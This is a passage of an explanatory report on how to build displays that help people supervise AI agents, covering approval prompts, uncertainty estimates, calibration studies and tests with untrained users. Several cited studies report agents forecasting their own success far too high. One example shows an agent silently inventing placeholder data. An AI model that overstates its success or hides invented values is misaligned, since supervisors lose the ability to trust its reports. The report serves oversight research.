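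| Not at all: allow | Reading permitted files, editing code that the owner can restore, working on a copy of the database | A record for later review |
| Not at all: block | Publishing customer data | A notice that the harness stopped the action |

The plan should present open choices to the owner as specific questions, such as "What should happen to the 312 orders with no date?" The owner has to answer a question like this, but can easily accept a ten-step plan with an "Approve" button without noticing that there is a choice to make.

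*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) has developers label each tool by its effects to determine which actions are irreversible. Tools that delete data, contact people or move money require the user's confirmation. Labeling is simple for a tool that only sends email, but for a command line the harness has to classify each command, preferably after running it on a copy.

If the classification works, such prompts should be rare. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls were irreversible, which would mean about four prompts in a run of 500 calls. Its own model made that estimate from individual calls, so the true figure could differ. Some of those actions may not need a prompt, because the owner has already specifically approved them or the harness always blocks them.

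Actions that the owner can reverse may still add up to something the owner would reject. In the invoice example, copying rows into a local file did no lasting harm until the agent tried to send the file. The harness can let the agent take such steps, but before any data leaves the shop, the harness should check where the data came from and how the agent changed it.

For the 40 accounts, the approval prompt could read: "Permanently delete 40 customer accounts and their 96 orders from the live database? You asked me to remove test accounts. This list contains customers who have not logged in for a year. The trial could not test whether customers would receive emails." The harness should supply the numbers and the source of the list, and link both to the evidence. It should also apply the owner's approval only to that exact command and list, and ask again if either changes.

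## Showing how uncertain the agent is

The approval prompt for the 40 accounts includes one specific doubt, about whether customers would receive emails. A supervisor may also want an overall estimate of how likely the agent is to be wrong. Any display can include one, because a language model will produce a percentage whenever it is prompted to. The percentage is useful only if it is related to how often the agent succeeds.

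### What a drone and a software agent can be unsure of

Uncertainty on a drone display usually concerns sensor error, missing information or the odds of success. A sensor may place a hazard a few metres from its true position, or nobody may know how long a search will take. Engineers can often calculate the odds of success from measurements. The drone that is 12 kilometres from home with 40% of its battery left will make it back if it uses no more than 3.33% per kilometre. If its consumption on past flights averaged 3% per kilometre, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, it should get home about 95% of the time.

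For a software agent, it helps to separate four kinds of doubt.

| Doubt about | Example from the online shop | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Should an order with no date keep a blank date? | Ask the owner |
| A fact | Does the live server run the same version of PostgreSQL as the copy? | Look it up |
| A step | Did the script copy every order? | Compare the two databases |
| The whole task | Will the shop work after the switch? | Rehearse, continue or stop |

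Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, divide uncertainty in a similar way and argue that a single score cannot show which response to the uncertainty is right. Asking the owner settles what to do with missing dates, but the owner may not know which version the server runs. The paper adds another source of uncertainty for groups of agents. An agent that accepts another agent's confident claim also takes on the uncertainty behind it, often with no record of where the claim came from.

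### Ways to estimate uncertainty

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most methods for estimating uncertainty come from research on single questions and answers. The method that needs the least computation is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A display should label this rating "asserted". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

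Token probabilities come from the model's calculations rather than its statements. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Low probabilities suggest uncertainty, but sometimes only about wording. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" give the same answer, so a model that splits probability between them can look unsure of the fact when it is not. High probabilities can also be misleading. Many computer systems count time from 1 January 1970, and programmers often use that date as a default, so a model might give it a high probability even though the shop's owner would reject it.

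Another method is to run the agent several times and count how often it reaches the same result. Disagreement is a useful warning, especially if the runs interpret the request differently, but agreement is weaker evidence because the runs may share a mistake. Magentic-UI consistently treated the family in the aquarium task as living outside Washington, so ten runs would probably have agreed on that. Repeated runs also multiply the cost, and they can't be used for steps such as emailing customers. Runs are also hard to compare, because two agents can take different routes that are equally good.

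A separate checker, either a different model or another copy of the same one, can read the agent's work and estimate how likely it is to be right. Its instructions can affect the estimate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a code change that was meant to make a book catalogue return an extra identifier, but failed. A checker asked only to assess the change gave it an 85% chance of being correct. A checker told to look for bugs gave it 25%, because it found that a later piece of code would drop the identifier from the output.

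### SAUP: combining doubts from a whole run

An agent can be sure of its last step and still be wrong because of an earlier one. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, therefore combine the uncertainty of every step. SAUP stands for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation, although the "situation awareness" here is an estimate of whether the agent is on course and has nothing to do with the supervisor's. The method has three stages:

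1. **Measure each step's uncertainty (U).** SAUP takes the probabilities of the tokens in the agent's reasoning and action, and averages their logarithms. A step with many unlikely tokens gets a high U.
2. **Give each step a weight (W).** A small language model measures how far the run has drifted from the original question, and how far the latest tool result is from what the agent was trying to do. A hidden Markov model, which infers a state that nobody can observe directly, uses these distances to estimate whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or far off course. Uncertainty counts for more when the agent seems to have drifted.
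3. **Combine the steps.** For a run of N steps, the formula is:

Uncertainty of the run = √[((W₁U₁)² + (W₂U₂)² + … + (W_N U_N)²) / N]

Suppose a run has three steps with uncertainties of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A method that uses only the last step gives 0.2. The formula with equal weights of 1 gives 0.38. If the agent strayed from its task at the second step and that step has a weight of 2, the result is 0.71. Squaring gives one very uncertain step more influence than it would have in an ordinary average.

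The researchers tested SAUP on question-answering agents that could search for information. They measured how often a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. With Llama 3 70B on a set of true-or-false questions, SAUP scored 0.78 and the best single-step method 0.61. With GPT-4o on another set, the two were nearly equal (0.778 and 0.772), and a simpler version that just gave later steps more weight beat both (0.797).

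These scores measure how well SAUP ranks runs by risk. They do not make its output a probability, so a display should not present 0.71 as "71% likely to fail". SAUP also needs example runs labelled by hand, and the SAUP paper warns that the method may not carry over to very complex situations.

### Why 98% per step can mean 36% overall

Another tempting way to combine steps is to multiply their chances of success. If an agent gets each of 50 independent steps right 98% of the time, its chance of getting all of them right is:

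0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

A display could therefore show "98% confident" beside every step of a run that will probably fail. But the 36% figure is not a reliable forecast, because it assumes that errors are unrelated and that the agent never corrects one.

| What happens in the 50 steps | Chance that the whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and permanent | 36% |
| The same, but the agent repairs half of its errors | 61% |
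| The same, but the agent repairs nine in ten | 90% |
| All the errors fall in the same 2% of runs | 98% |
| Every run contains exactly one error, at a varying step | 0% |
| Errors are independent and permanent, but the true rate is 95% per step | 8% |

Errors might fall in the same runs if every step relies on one password that has expired 2% of the time, because each run then either works or fails throughout. Lin and colleagues give a smaller example with two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying those rates gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The true figure is 50% if both steps need heads on the same coin toss, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails, even though the confidence given for each step is accurate in both cases.

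In tests on a simulated household, Lin and colleagues found that errors tended to cluster, so multiplying the steps' measured success rates underestimated the reliability of runs of more than a few steps. Because clustering makes these forecasts too low, a forecast that is far too high probably results from step confidences that are too high. In the last row of the table, a difference of three percentage points per step cuts the chance of success from 36% to 8%.

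Recovery matters because the agent can easily detect many of its errors. When it mistypes a command, for example, it gets an error message and tries again. It gets no such message when it invents a date, so it may repair most of its errors and still leave the ones that a supervisor most needs to find.

Multiplying the stages' success rates does work if each rate counts only runs that passed every earlier stage. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) measured such rates on long command-line tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, 47% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's runs and 16% of GLM-5.3-Flash's runs passed every segment. Success can fall even faster as a task gets longer. In simulated physical tasks from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), the older Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 96% of the time on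 the shortest version and 4% on the longest.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes that an agent's confidence at each step should estimate whether the whole task will succeed. Confidence that a single step is "right" is often hard to define, because several next steps may be reasonable. An estimate of task success is more useful to the supervisor, but agents may not be able to make it early enough. *Last Step Matters* (2026) examined research agents on runs of at least 11 steps and found that measures of uncertainty predicted failure only weakly until 80–90% of the run was over. A risk gauge that updated throughout such a run would therefore give the supervisor little information for most of it.

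### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated agent gives tasks an 80% chance of success, about 80% of them succeed. A single run isn't enough to show whether an agent is calibrated, so testing this requires a record of many forecasts and outcomes.

The Brier score measures how far forecasts are from what happened. Each outcome counts as 1 for success or 0 for failure:

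Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose three agents each forecast the same ten tasks, of which six succeed.

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every task | No | 0.33 |
| 60% for every task | Yes | 0.24 |
| 80% for five tasks, of which four succeed; 40% for the other five, of which two succeed | Yes | 0.20 |

For the 90% forecasts, each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.3, and dividing by ten gives 0.33.

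An agent that forecasts a 60% chance of success on every task is calibrated if it succeeds on 60% of them, but its forecasts don't help a supervisor choose which tasks to review. A display needs forecasts that are calibrated and also show which tasks are more likely to fail. Forecasting 50% for every task gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the outcomes.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

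Kaddour and colleagues asked for such forecasts on 100 real software problems, before, during and after the work. The forecaster was another copy of the model that did the task, and it could read the code but not run it. In one version of the final forecast, the researchers told it to look for bugs first.

| Model | Before | Three-quarters through | After | After looking for bugs | Actual success |
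|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

(The forecasts before the work and after the bug search are calculated from the published gaps between forecast and actual success.)

The final forecasts were about two to three and a half times too high. Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.26 to 0.78 for the forecasts made before and after the work and for combinations of the two. Forecasting 50% for every task would have scored 0.25, better than all of them.

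For all three models, forecasts made after seeing the finished code separated successes from failures slightly less well than forecasts made before the work, but the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code distracts the forecaster from how hard the task is.

Looking for bugs lowered the forecasts, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered them about equally for good and bad work. A statistical correction of its ordinary forecasts produced much better calibration, but that kind of correction adds no information about which tasks will fail. Because the ordinary forecasts barely separated good work from bad, a corrected display would have shown close to 35% for most tasks.

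Agreement between models was also a poor guide to accuracy. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Studies conflict on how confidence changes during a run. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, but it fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points). In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models for a forecast after every tool call on 499 software problems. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. The studies used different models and problems, and Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent itself instead of a second copy. A change in displayed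 confidence could therefore reflect the way forecasts are collected more than how the work is going.

Experience of failure helped only partly. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding jobs in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that a model could do about half of them. The models saw the results of the jobs they had accepted, but even at the ninth job, every model still predicted success more than half the time on average. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, learned to turn down more jobs and earned more as a result.

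The models in both studies are now old, but a newer study found the same problem. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. The models could test their work on practice cases, but their final scores depended on hidden ones. Each model then read the log of its run and forecast its final score. All 14 forecast too high, by an average of 21 points on a 100-point scale. They also gave ranges that should have contained the score 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 55% of the time.

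Even when the agents knew their scores on the practice cases, they overestimated the hidden score by 18.5 points, because they expected the hidden cases to be more like the practice cases than they were. Cole and colleagues found that, for the same reason, telling agents to do more checking on the practice cases did not improve their hidden scores.

The forecasts were still useful for comparing attempts. When the researchers picked, of eight attempts, the one with the highest forecast, they got 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought, compared with 50% when they picked by practice score. An agent's confidence may help a supervisor decide which of several versions to review first, even if the percentage is far too high.

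### Hedged and confident wording

An agent can also express doubt in words, and readers react to the wording separately from the facts. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tests this by giving explanations with and without errors a hedged tone ("might", "perhaps"), a neutral one ("likely") or a confident one ("definitely"). It cites several earlier studies in which hedged wording lowered people's trust and confident wording raised it, even for wrong answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds that people also rely too much on confident answers in languages other than English.

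Language models rarely hedge without prompting. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* reviews research which found that models tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express doubt. It also cites a study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If agents behave the same way, they may omit warnings when a supervisor most needs them.

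A loss of trust is not necessarily harmful, since trust in the convoy experiment was lowest with the display that led to the fewest wrong acceptances. But hedging helps only if it falls mainly on the claims that are wrong. If the shop's agent wrote "this may contain errors" at the end of every report, the owner could either distrust all the reports or ignore the phrase. Neither response would help the owner find the missing dates. This research also concerns answers and short explanations, so it is unclear how a supervisor would react to repeated hedging in a long trace.

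### A score or a specific doubt

Two messages about the shop's orders show the difference:

- "Migration complete. Confidence: 87%."
- "312 orders had no date. I entered 1 January 1970. Should they stay blank instead?"

The owner can answer the question in a few seconds. The percentage doesn't show what might be wrong, so an owner who wanted to reduce the remaining 13% of doubt would have to check everything. The experiments with drone operators are consistent with this. A line about fog gave people a reason to reject a plan, but knowing the age of a report gave them nothing to check.

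The agent has to be specific about what it doubts. In about half the runs in Cole and colleagues' study, the agent named a risk that its work would not hold up on new cases, yet the forecasts for those runs were as inflated as the rest. Giving a general warning evidently did not make the agents lower their estimates. A cue attached to one entry in the assumptions list is more useful because it shows the owner which orders are affected and what choice to make about them.

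A percentage has a place when a supervisor has to rank many similar tasks and the harness has a record of how past forecasts turned out. It is better to show no number in these cases:

- **Nobody has compared the agent's forecasts with results on similar tasks.** Even a short record is weak evidence. If 16 of 20 tasks succeeded, the true success rate could easily be 60% or 90%.
- **The model, its tools or the type of task has changed.** The old record may no longer apply.
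- **The request is ambiguous.** Until the owner decides what should happen to orders with no date, "87% likely to succeed" has no clear meaning.
- **The number is almost the same for every task.** It cannot help anyone choose what to review.
- **The decision depends mainly on the harm an error would do.** Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file with emailing the wrong person. Both errors might have a 5% chance, but only the email needs a person's approval.

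If the harness does have a suitable record, it can show the results directly: "48 of this agent's last 60 data migrations passed an independent check." This describes past work without claiming a precise chance of success for the current run, and it lets the supervisor see how much evidence there is. This message should appear below the question about the 312 orders, because a good record on other migrations does not help the owner decide what to do with a missing date.

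## Supporting supervisors who have had no training

People who supervise machines usually get the technical knowledge they need from training, but few users of agents have been trained. The shop's owner can decide whether an order with no date should stay blank, because that is a question about the shop. Judging whether a migration script will lock the live database for an hour requires knowledge of PostgreSQL, and the owner may have turned to an agent because nobody at the shop had it.

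### What operator training provides

A trained drone operator has domain knowledge, such as how wind drains a battery. Training also teaches operators how the machine fails. An operator who knows that satellite positioning gets worse between tall buildings will distrust the map there, even if the display shows no warning. Operators rehearse their responses to rare events, such as a lost radio link, so they don't have to invent one during a flight. Certification adds an outside check, because somebody has tested the operator and could have refused permission to fly.

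In the United States, people who fly small drones commercially need a remote pilot certificate, which requires a knowledge test. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Automation would do the routine flying, and a flight coordinator would monitor the aircraft and intervene when necessary. According to AIN's *Drone Industry Faces Talent Crunch* (2026), a company that now runs a handful of drones at once under an FAA waiver might run 100 or 200 under Part 108.

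CSIS's think-tank analysis *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that, under Part 108, pilots would no longer need the traditional certificate. The company would be responsible for training them and would have to employ an operations supervisor to oversee safety. Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025) adds that this supervisor would be accountable for whether that training is adequate. According to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, a federal office began its review of the final rule on 10 July, and the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue it.

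The proposal drops the individual certificate, but somebody still has to train the supervisors and take responsibility for the result. An employer could do this for staff who use agents, but a person who starts a coding agent at home has no organisation to do it.

### Users who lack the skill they delegate

The gap is clearest in "vibe coding", in which people create software by describing it to a model and judge the result mainly by running it. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who work this way, including non-coders, novices and professional developers. Awareness of the risks was widespread in all three groups, but the ability to evaluate, debug and verify code depended on experience. A general warning that the agent may be wrong adds little, because most of these users already know it.

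*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 sources from outside academic publishing, describes "vulnerable developers" who can build software but cannot debug it. Many users skipped testing or left it to the AI. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a non-professional who pasted 31 error messages in a row into the model. In Sheridan's terms, this person intervened 31 times, but the harness could have sent the same messages automatically.

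Even users who learn an agent's weaknesses may have to start again when the vendor changes the model. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on the same 4,900 school mathematics problems and looked for types of problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such types and GPT-4o had one. If a course had warned users about all five of GPT-3.5-turbo's types, at least four of the warnings would have been out of date for anyone who switched to GPT-4o.

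### Correct code, silent defects and visible failures

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people of different skill levels catch a coding agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used the agent to write six small functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one that passed the supplied checks but had a silent defect, and one that visibly failed the checks. The researchers varied the order between participants and told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed.

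One task was to calculate a member's balance from their charges and refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the balance should be zero but the code would return $50.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study recorded an outcome (39%).

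| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The beginner and advanced groups are very small, and the beginners resolved only two defects. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants resolved 75% of the billing defects but 8% of those in a task about overlapping classes. The link with programming skill is plausible, but these percentages would probably change with other tasks.

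How often people delegated multi-step tasks to agents had no detectable association with their success at resolving silent defects. People may learn little about oversight from everyday use because they seldom find out which errors they missed.

Participants were also poor judges of their own results. In 34 of the 43 missed cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence barely changed in the second round, even though they had seen their earlier mistakes. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish caught defects from missed ones. Software that offered help only when a user seemed unsure would have offered none in most of the missed cases.

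Most participants did more than run the required checks. The table shows how far they got with the 71 silent defects.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not resolve it | 4 |
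| Resolved the defect | 28 |

The largest group of failures came from people who checked without asking what could be wrong. A button that makes users run more tests would probably not help them much. They need help choosing a test that could fail, and some also need help reading the result.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Only six people had the second sequence, and the tasks differed, although the gap remained after a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The overall figures also imply one more success than these two groups contain, which would raise the 9% to 18% if it belongs to the smaller group. Overall, participants resolved 40% of silent defects that came after a visible failure in the same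 round and 39% of those that came before one. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore call the short-lived effect suggestive.

Participants also had more reason for suspicion than most users, because the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of every six tasks. But one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. People might check more carefully when their own customers could receive the wrong bill.

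### What 400,000 real sessions add

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task, meaning knowledge of the problem but not necessarily of programming. An accountant who has never used Python could count as an expert by specifying the exact rules for a reconciliation script and noticing a case it mishandles.

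Anthropic counts a session as a "verified success" if a model judges that the user achieved their aim and the transcript contains at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matches the request, or the user's explicit approval. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject may bring much of the benefit.

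Expertise also mattered in sessions with clear signs of trouble. The verified success rate in these sessions rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of them without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. This need not conflict with the effect of Python skill in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, because the two studies measure different kinds of expertise. A bookkeeper who cannot read code, for example, might think of the refund test immediately.

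The two studies also measure different kinds of success. Anthropic's method could count the function as a verified success if it ignored refunds but passed its checks and satisfied a confident user. All 43 missed defects in the experiment were in code that had passed its checks. Anthropic's data can show who gets a result they accept in real work and who gives up, but not how many accepted results contain unnoticed errors. Dissanayake and colleagues could measure what people missed because they knew where the defects were, but their experiment cannot show how common such defects are outside the laboratory.

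The link between expertise and success in Anthropic's data may also be partly circular. The expertise rating depends on signs such as what users ask Claude to verify and whether they correct it, and success is judged from the same transcript. A session that goes well may therefore make its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions that were similar in type of work and estimated value, which reduces other differences between users but does not remove this problem.

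### Barriers for first-time users

People who have never used an agent may struggle before they get to checking its work. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people who often used chatbots but were new to agents. The participants used Manus and OpenAI's Operator, which can both control a computer, to plan holidays, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. The researchers chose simple tasks, and participants generally completed them, but five barriers made the agents harder to use.

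| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| Users misunderstood what the agent could do | Some requested only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task |
| The agent presumed trust | Some users did not want to give it access to their accounts |
| The agent did not fit the way people worked | Some wanted to pause it or make a small correction, but felt they had to start again |
| Communication took too much effort | Long, uniform logs made important events hard to find |
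| The agent judged its own progress poorly | It repeated actions that could not work on a blocked website |

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. Many did not notice when Operator failed, because it often froze without an error message. Some blamed their own computers or the website. A clear "stalled" status on the display would address this without users having to learn how a browser agent works.

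Operator's "Take Over" button caused a different misunderstanding. When Operator needed the user to sign in to Google Slides, it asked them to "Take Over". One participant thought they had to make the presentation themselves and complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". A trained supervisor would have learned what the button meant. For untrained users, the prompt could say "Sign in to Google Slides, then return control to the agent".

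Agents also used tools that participants did not know. One user was surprised that Manus made slides by writing HTML, the code behind web pages. Someone who cannot read HTML cannot supervise that step from the code, but they can judge a preview of the slide.

Participants still rated both products favourably, perhaps partly because the agents were new to them. Average usability scores ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100 across tasks. Satisfaction, like confidence in the coding experiment, was poor evidence that users could supervise the work. Both products have changed since the study, and Shome and colleagues did not test the improvements they proposed.

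### Remedies and where they come from

Designers can try to give users some of what operators learn in training, or arrange the work so that users need less of it. Only some of the possible remedies come from research on automation, and the evidence that they work for agents is uneven.

| Remedy | Origin | Evidence with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with planted failures | Simulator training for operators | Indirect |
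| Checks written before the run | Software development | Indirect, and mostly from programmers |
| Plain-language consequences | Research on warnings and operator displays | Direct, from simulated approval requests |
| Decisions routed to someone qualified | Division of roles among operators | No known direct test |
| Narrower permissions | Computer security | Direct for automatic blocking; incident reports for the wider claim |

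### Practice with planted failures

A simulator lets pilots experience an engine failure they may never face in flight. An equivalent for agents would give users short tasks, plant errors in some of the results and then show users what they missed.

The second round of Dissanayake and colleagues' study comes close to a trial of this idea. After participants saw their first results, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. They added checks in about 92% of cases in both rounds, but in the second they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%, and their checks tended to be better aimed. One participant had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions".

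The researchers had no comparison group that repeated the exercise without feedback, so practice with the interface may explain part of the improvement. If the effect of a visible failure really fades after one correct task, a single lesson may not last either. Drone regulators also seem to expect training to fade, since Autonomy Global's *FAA’s Proposed Part 108 Rule* describes recurrent training for each role.

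Stringham and colleagues tested teaching more directly, although with multiple-choice questions instead of agents. They taught 20 people about a model's strengths and weaknesses, and 18 became better at predicting when it would be wrong. Participants answered the same questions before and after, and the study had no untaught group. Some applied the lessons too widely. Their accuracy in predicting failures on questions about moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%.

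An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, which Stringham's group revisited, found that such teaching did not improve the answers people gave with the model's help. A person can know that a model is weak at statistics and still be unable to do the statistics. For agents, teaching people to construct a revealing test, such as the equal charge and refund, may be more useful than listing one model's weaknesses. Such a lesson would also still apply after a model update, but nobody seems to have tested it with untrained users.

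### Checks written before the run

A user who knows the subject can write down some expected results before the agent starts. For the billing function, one line would be enough: "A $50 charge and a $50 refund leave a balance of zero." The harness can turn this into a test and run it when the agent stops. The user does not need to read Python, and the agent's finished work cannot influence the expected result.

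The user still has to think of refunds. Examples can also cover only a small part of a large task, so this remedy is most useful for a few serious errors.

Asking the agent to write the checks saves effort, but the user then has to judge the checks too. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali, et al., 2026) reports a study in which 86 Python programmers saw short functions with model-written checks and decided whether the checks were correct. They judged 74% of the correct checks accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both.

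Such an error is easy to miss, as one of the paper's examples shows. A function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance, but the generated check ignores pairs of equal numbers, which are as close as two numbers can be. In the code, the mistake is a short condition at the end of a line. It is easier to see with a concrete question: "In the list 3, 3, 8, are any two numbers less than 1 apart?" The harness could ask users questions like this, but the experiment did not test that format.

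The programmers judged checks written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models. Newer models may write fewer wrong checks, but having fewer would not make the remaining ones easier to recognise.

### Consequences in plain language

The same experiment gives a reason for caution about plain-language explanations. Comments describing the checks did not improve participants' accuracy overall. Participants were less accurate when the comments were wrong, too strict or incomplete than when they were exact. Yet these poor comments raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comments.

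A comment of this kind explains code in words, and the explanation can be wrong. A message like "this will permanently delete 40 accounts and 96 orders" describes a consequence that the harness can measure on a copy. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment with simulated agents, people approved far fewer forbidden actions when the prompt included accurate information about where a file came from. This supports showing relevant facts, although the study did not compare trained and untrained supervisors.

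The wording should connect the fact to something the user knows. "The migration takes an exclusive lock on the orders table" means little to most shop owners. "Customers will be unable to place orders for about 40 minutes" lets the owner choose a quiet time to run it. If the harness has not measured the delay, the display should label it "asserted".

### Passing a decision to someone qualified

Some decisions are too technical for the owner even when explained in plain language. The owner can choose when the shop goes offline, but a database administrator should judge whether the backup will work. The display could send that question to the administrator with the backup logs and the result of a trial restoration, while the owner keeps the decisions about customers and dates.

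Users should not have to recognise every such decision themselves. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so many would not have known when to ask for help. Fixed rules are safer; for example, the harness could require an administrator's approval for any change to the live database, whoever started the agent.

This arrangement resembles the division between flight coordinators and operations supervisors in the FAA's proposal, but its value for software agents is uncertain. The qualified person has to understand the task, may take hours to reply and can make mistakes. Even the advanced programmers left 43% of the silent defects unresolved. Someone working alone may need to pay a contractor, which makes sense when the agent is handling a shop's entire order history but not when it is planning a holiday.

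### Narrower permissions

Limiting what an agent can access protects users who don't notice its mistakes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 695 documented incidents and identifies 12 kinds of failure, each of which occurred at both levels of autonomy in the study. How far a failure spread, and whether anyone could undo it, depended on how people had set up the agent. This suggests that asking for more approvals may not fix the underlying failure, while narrower access can limit its effects. Incident reports cannot be used to measure how many failures a given restriction would prevent, because they omit runs in which nothing went wrong.

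More direct evidence supports automatic blocking. Hossain and colleagues' monitor sharply reduced one agent's forbidden actions without relying on the user to detect the attack.

Someone still has to choose the limits, and a novice may grant broad access just to make an error message go away. A vendor or employer could therefore start the agent with access to a copy of the shop's database and no ability to email customers. The owner could then add access for a specific task and a limited time, after seeing what the new access would allow the agent to do.

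Permissions do not show whether permitted work is correct. An agent allowed to edit only the billing function can still write code that ignores refunds. The owner would need the $50 test, or someone who could think of it, before using that code to bill customers.

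## Testing whether a display improves supervision

A team that builds a supervision display can test it by planting errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, and counting how many of them people catch. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum discuss how to test for the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires. They write that checklists are simple but may not work, while experiments with real overseers take a lot of resources. For example, a checklist can confirm that a display has a stop button, but it takes an experiment to find out whether people stop the right runs.

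### A test procedure

1. **Choose tasks from real work.** Record the agent doing jobs that its users delegate, such as the shop's migration, and replay the recordings so that every participant judges the same runs. Nobody can redirect a recording, so a display meant to help people intervene also needs a test with live runs.
2. **Plant errors of several kinds.** These could include a crossed limit, an invented value, a skipped requirement, a false claim in the report and a wrong forecast. Some errors should be in the display itself. Hossain and colleagues call for a study that shows people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.
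3. **Give the displays the same facts.** This isolates the effect of the layout, as in the ledger study's comparison with the chronological log.
4. **Assign people at random and prepare them as real users would be.** If customers will get no training, participants should get none either. They should not know how many runs contain errors.
5. **Measure both kinds of mistake, and what it costs to avoid them.** For each run, record whether the person caught the error or wrongly rejected good work, how long they took and how confident they were. Add a workload questionnaire at the end.
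6. **Settle the analysis beforehand.** Choose the main outcome and the number of participants before seeing any results.

A test of a display should score catching errors separately from getting them fixed, because a display could improve the first without improving the second. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured how often people correctly judged whether a model's answers were right, and how often their feedback on a wrong answer led the model to a right one.

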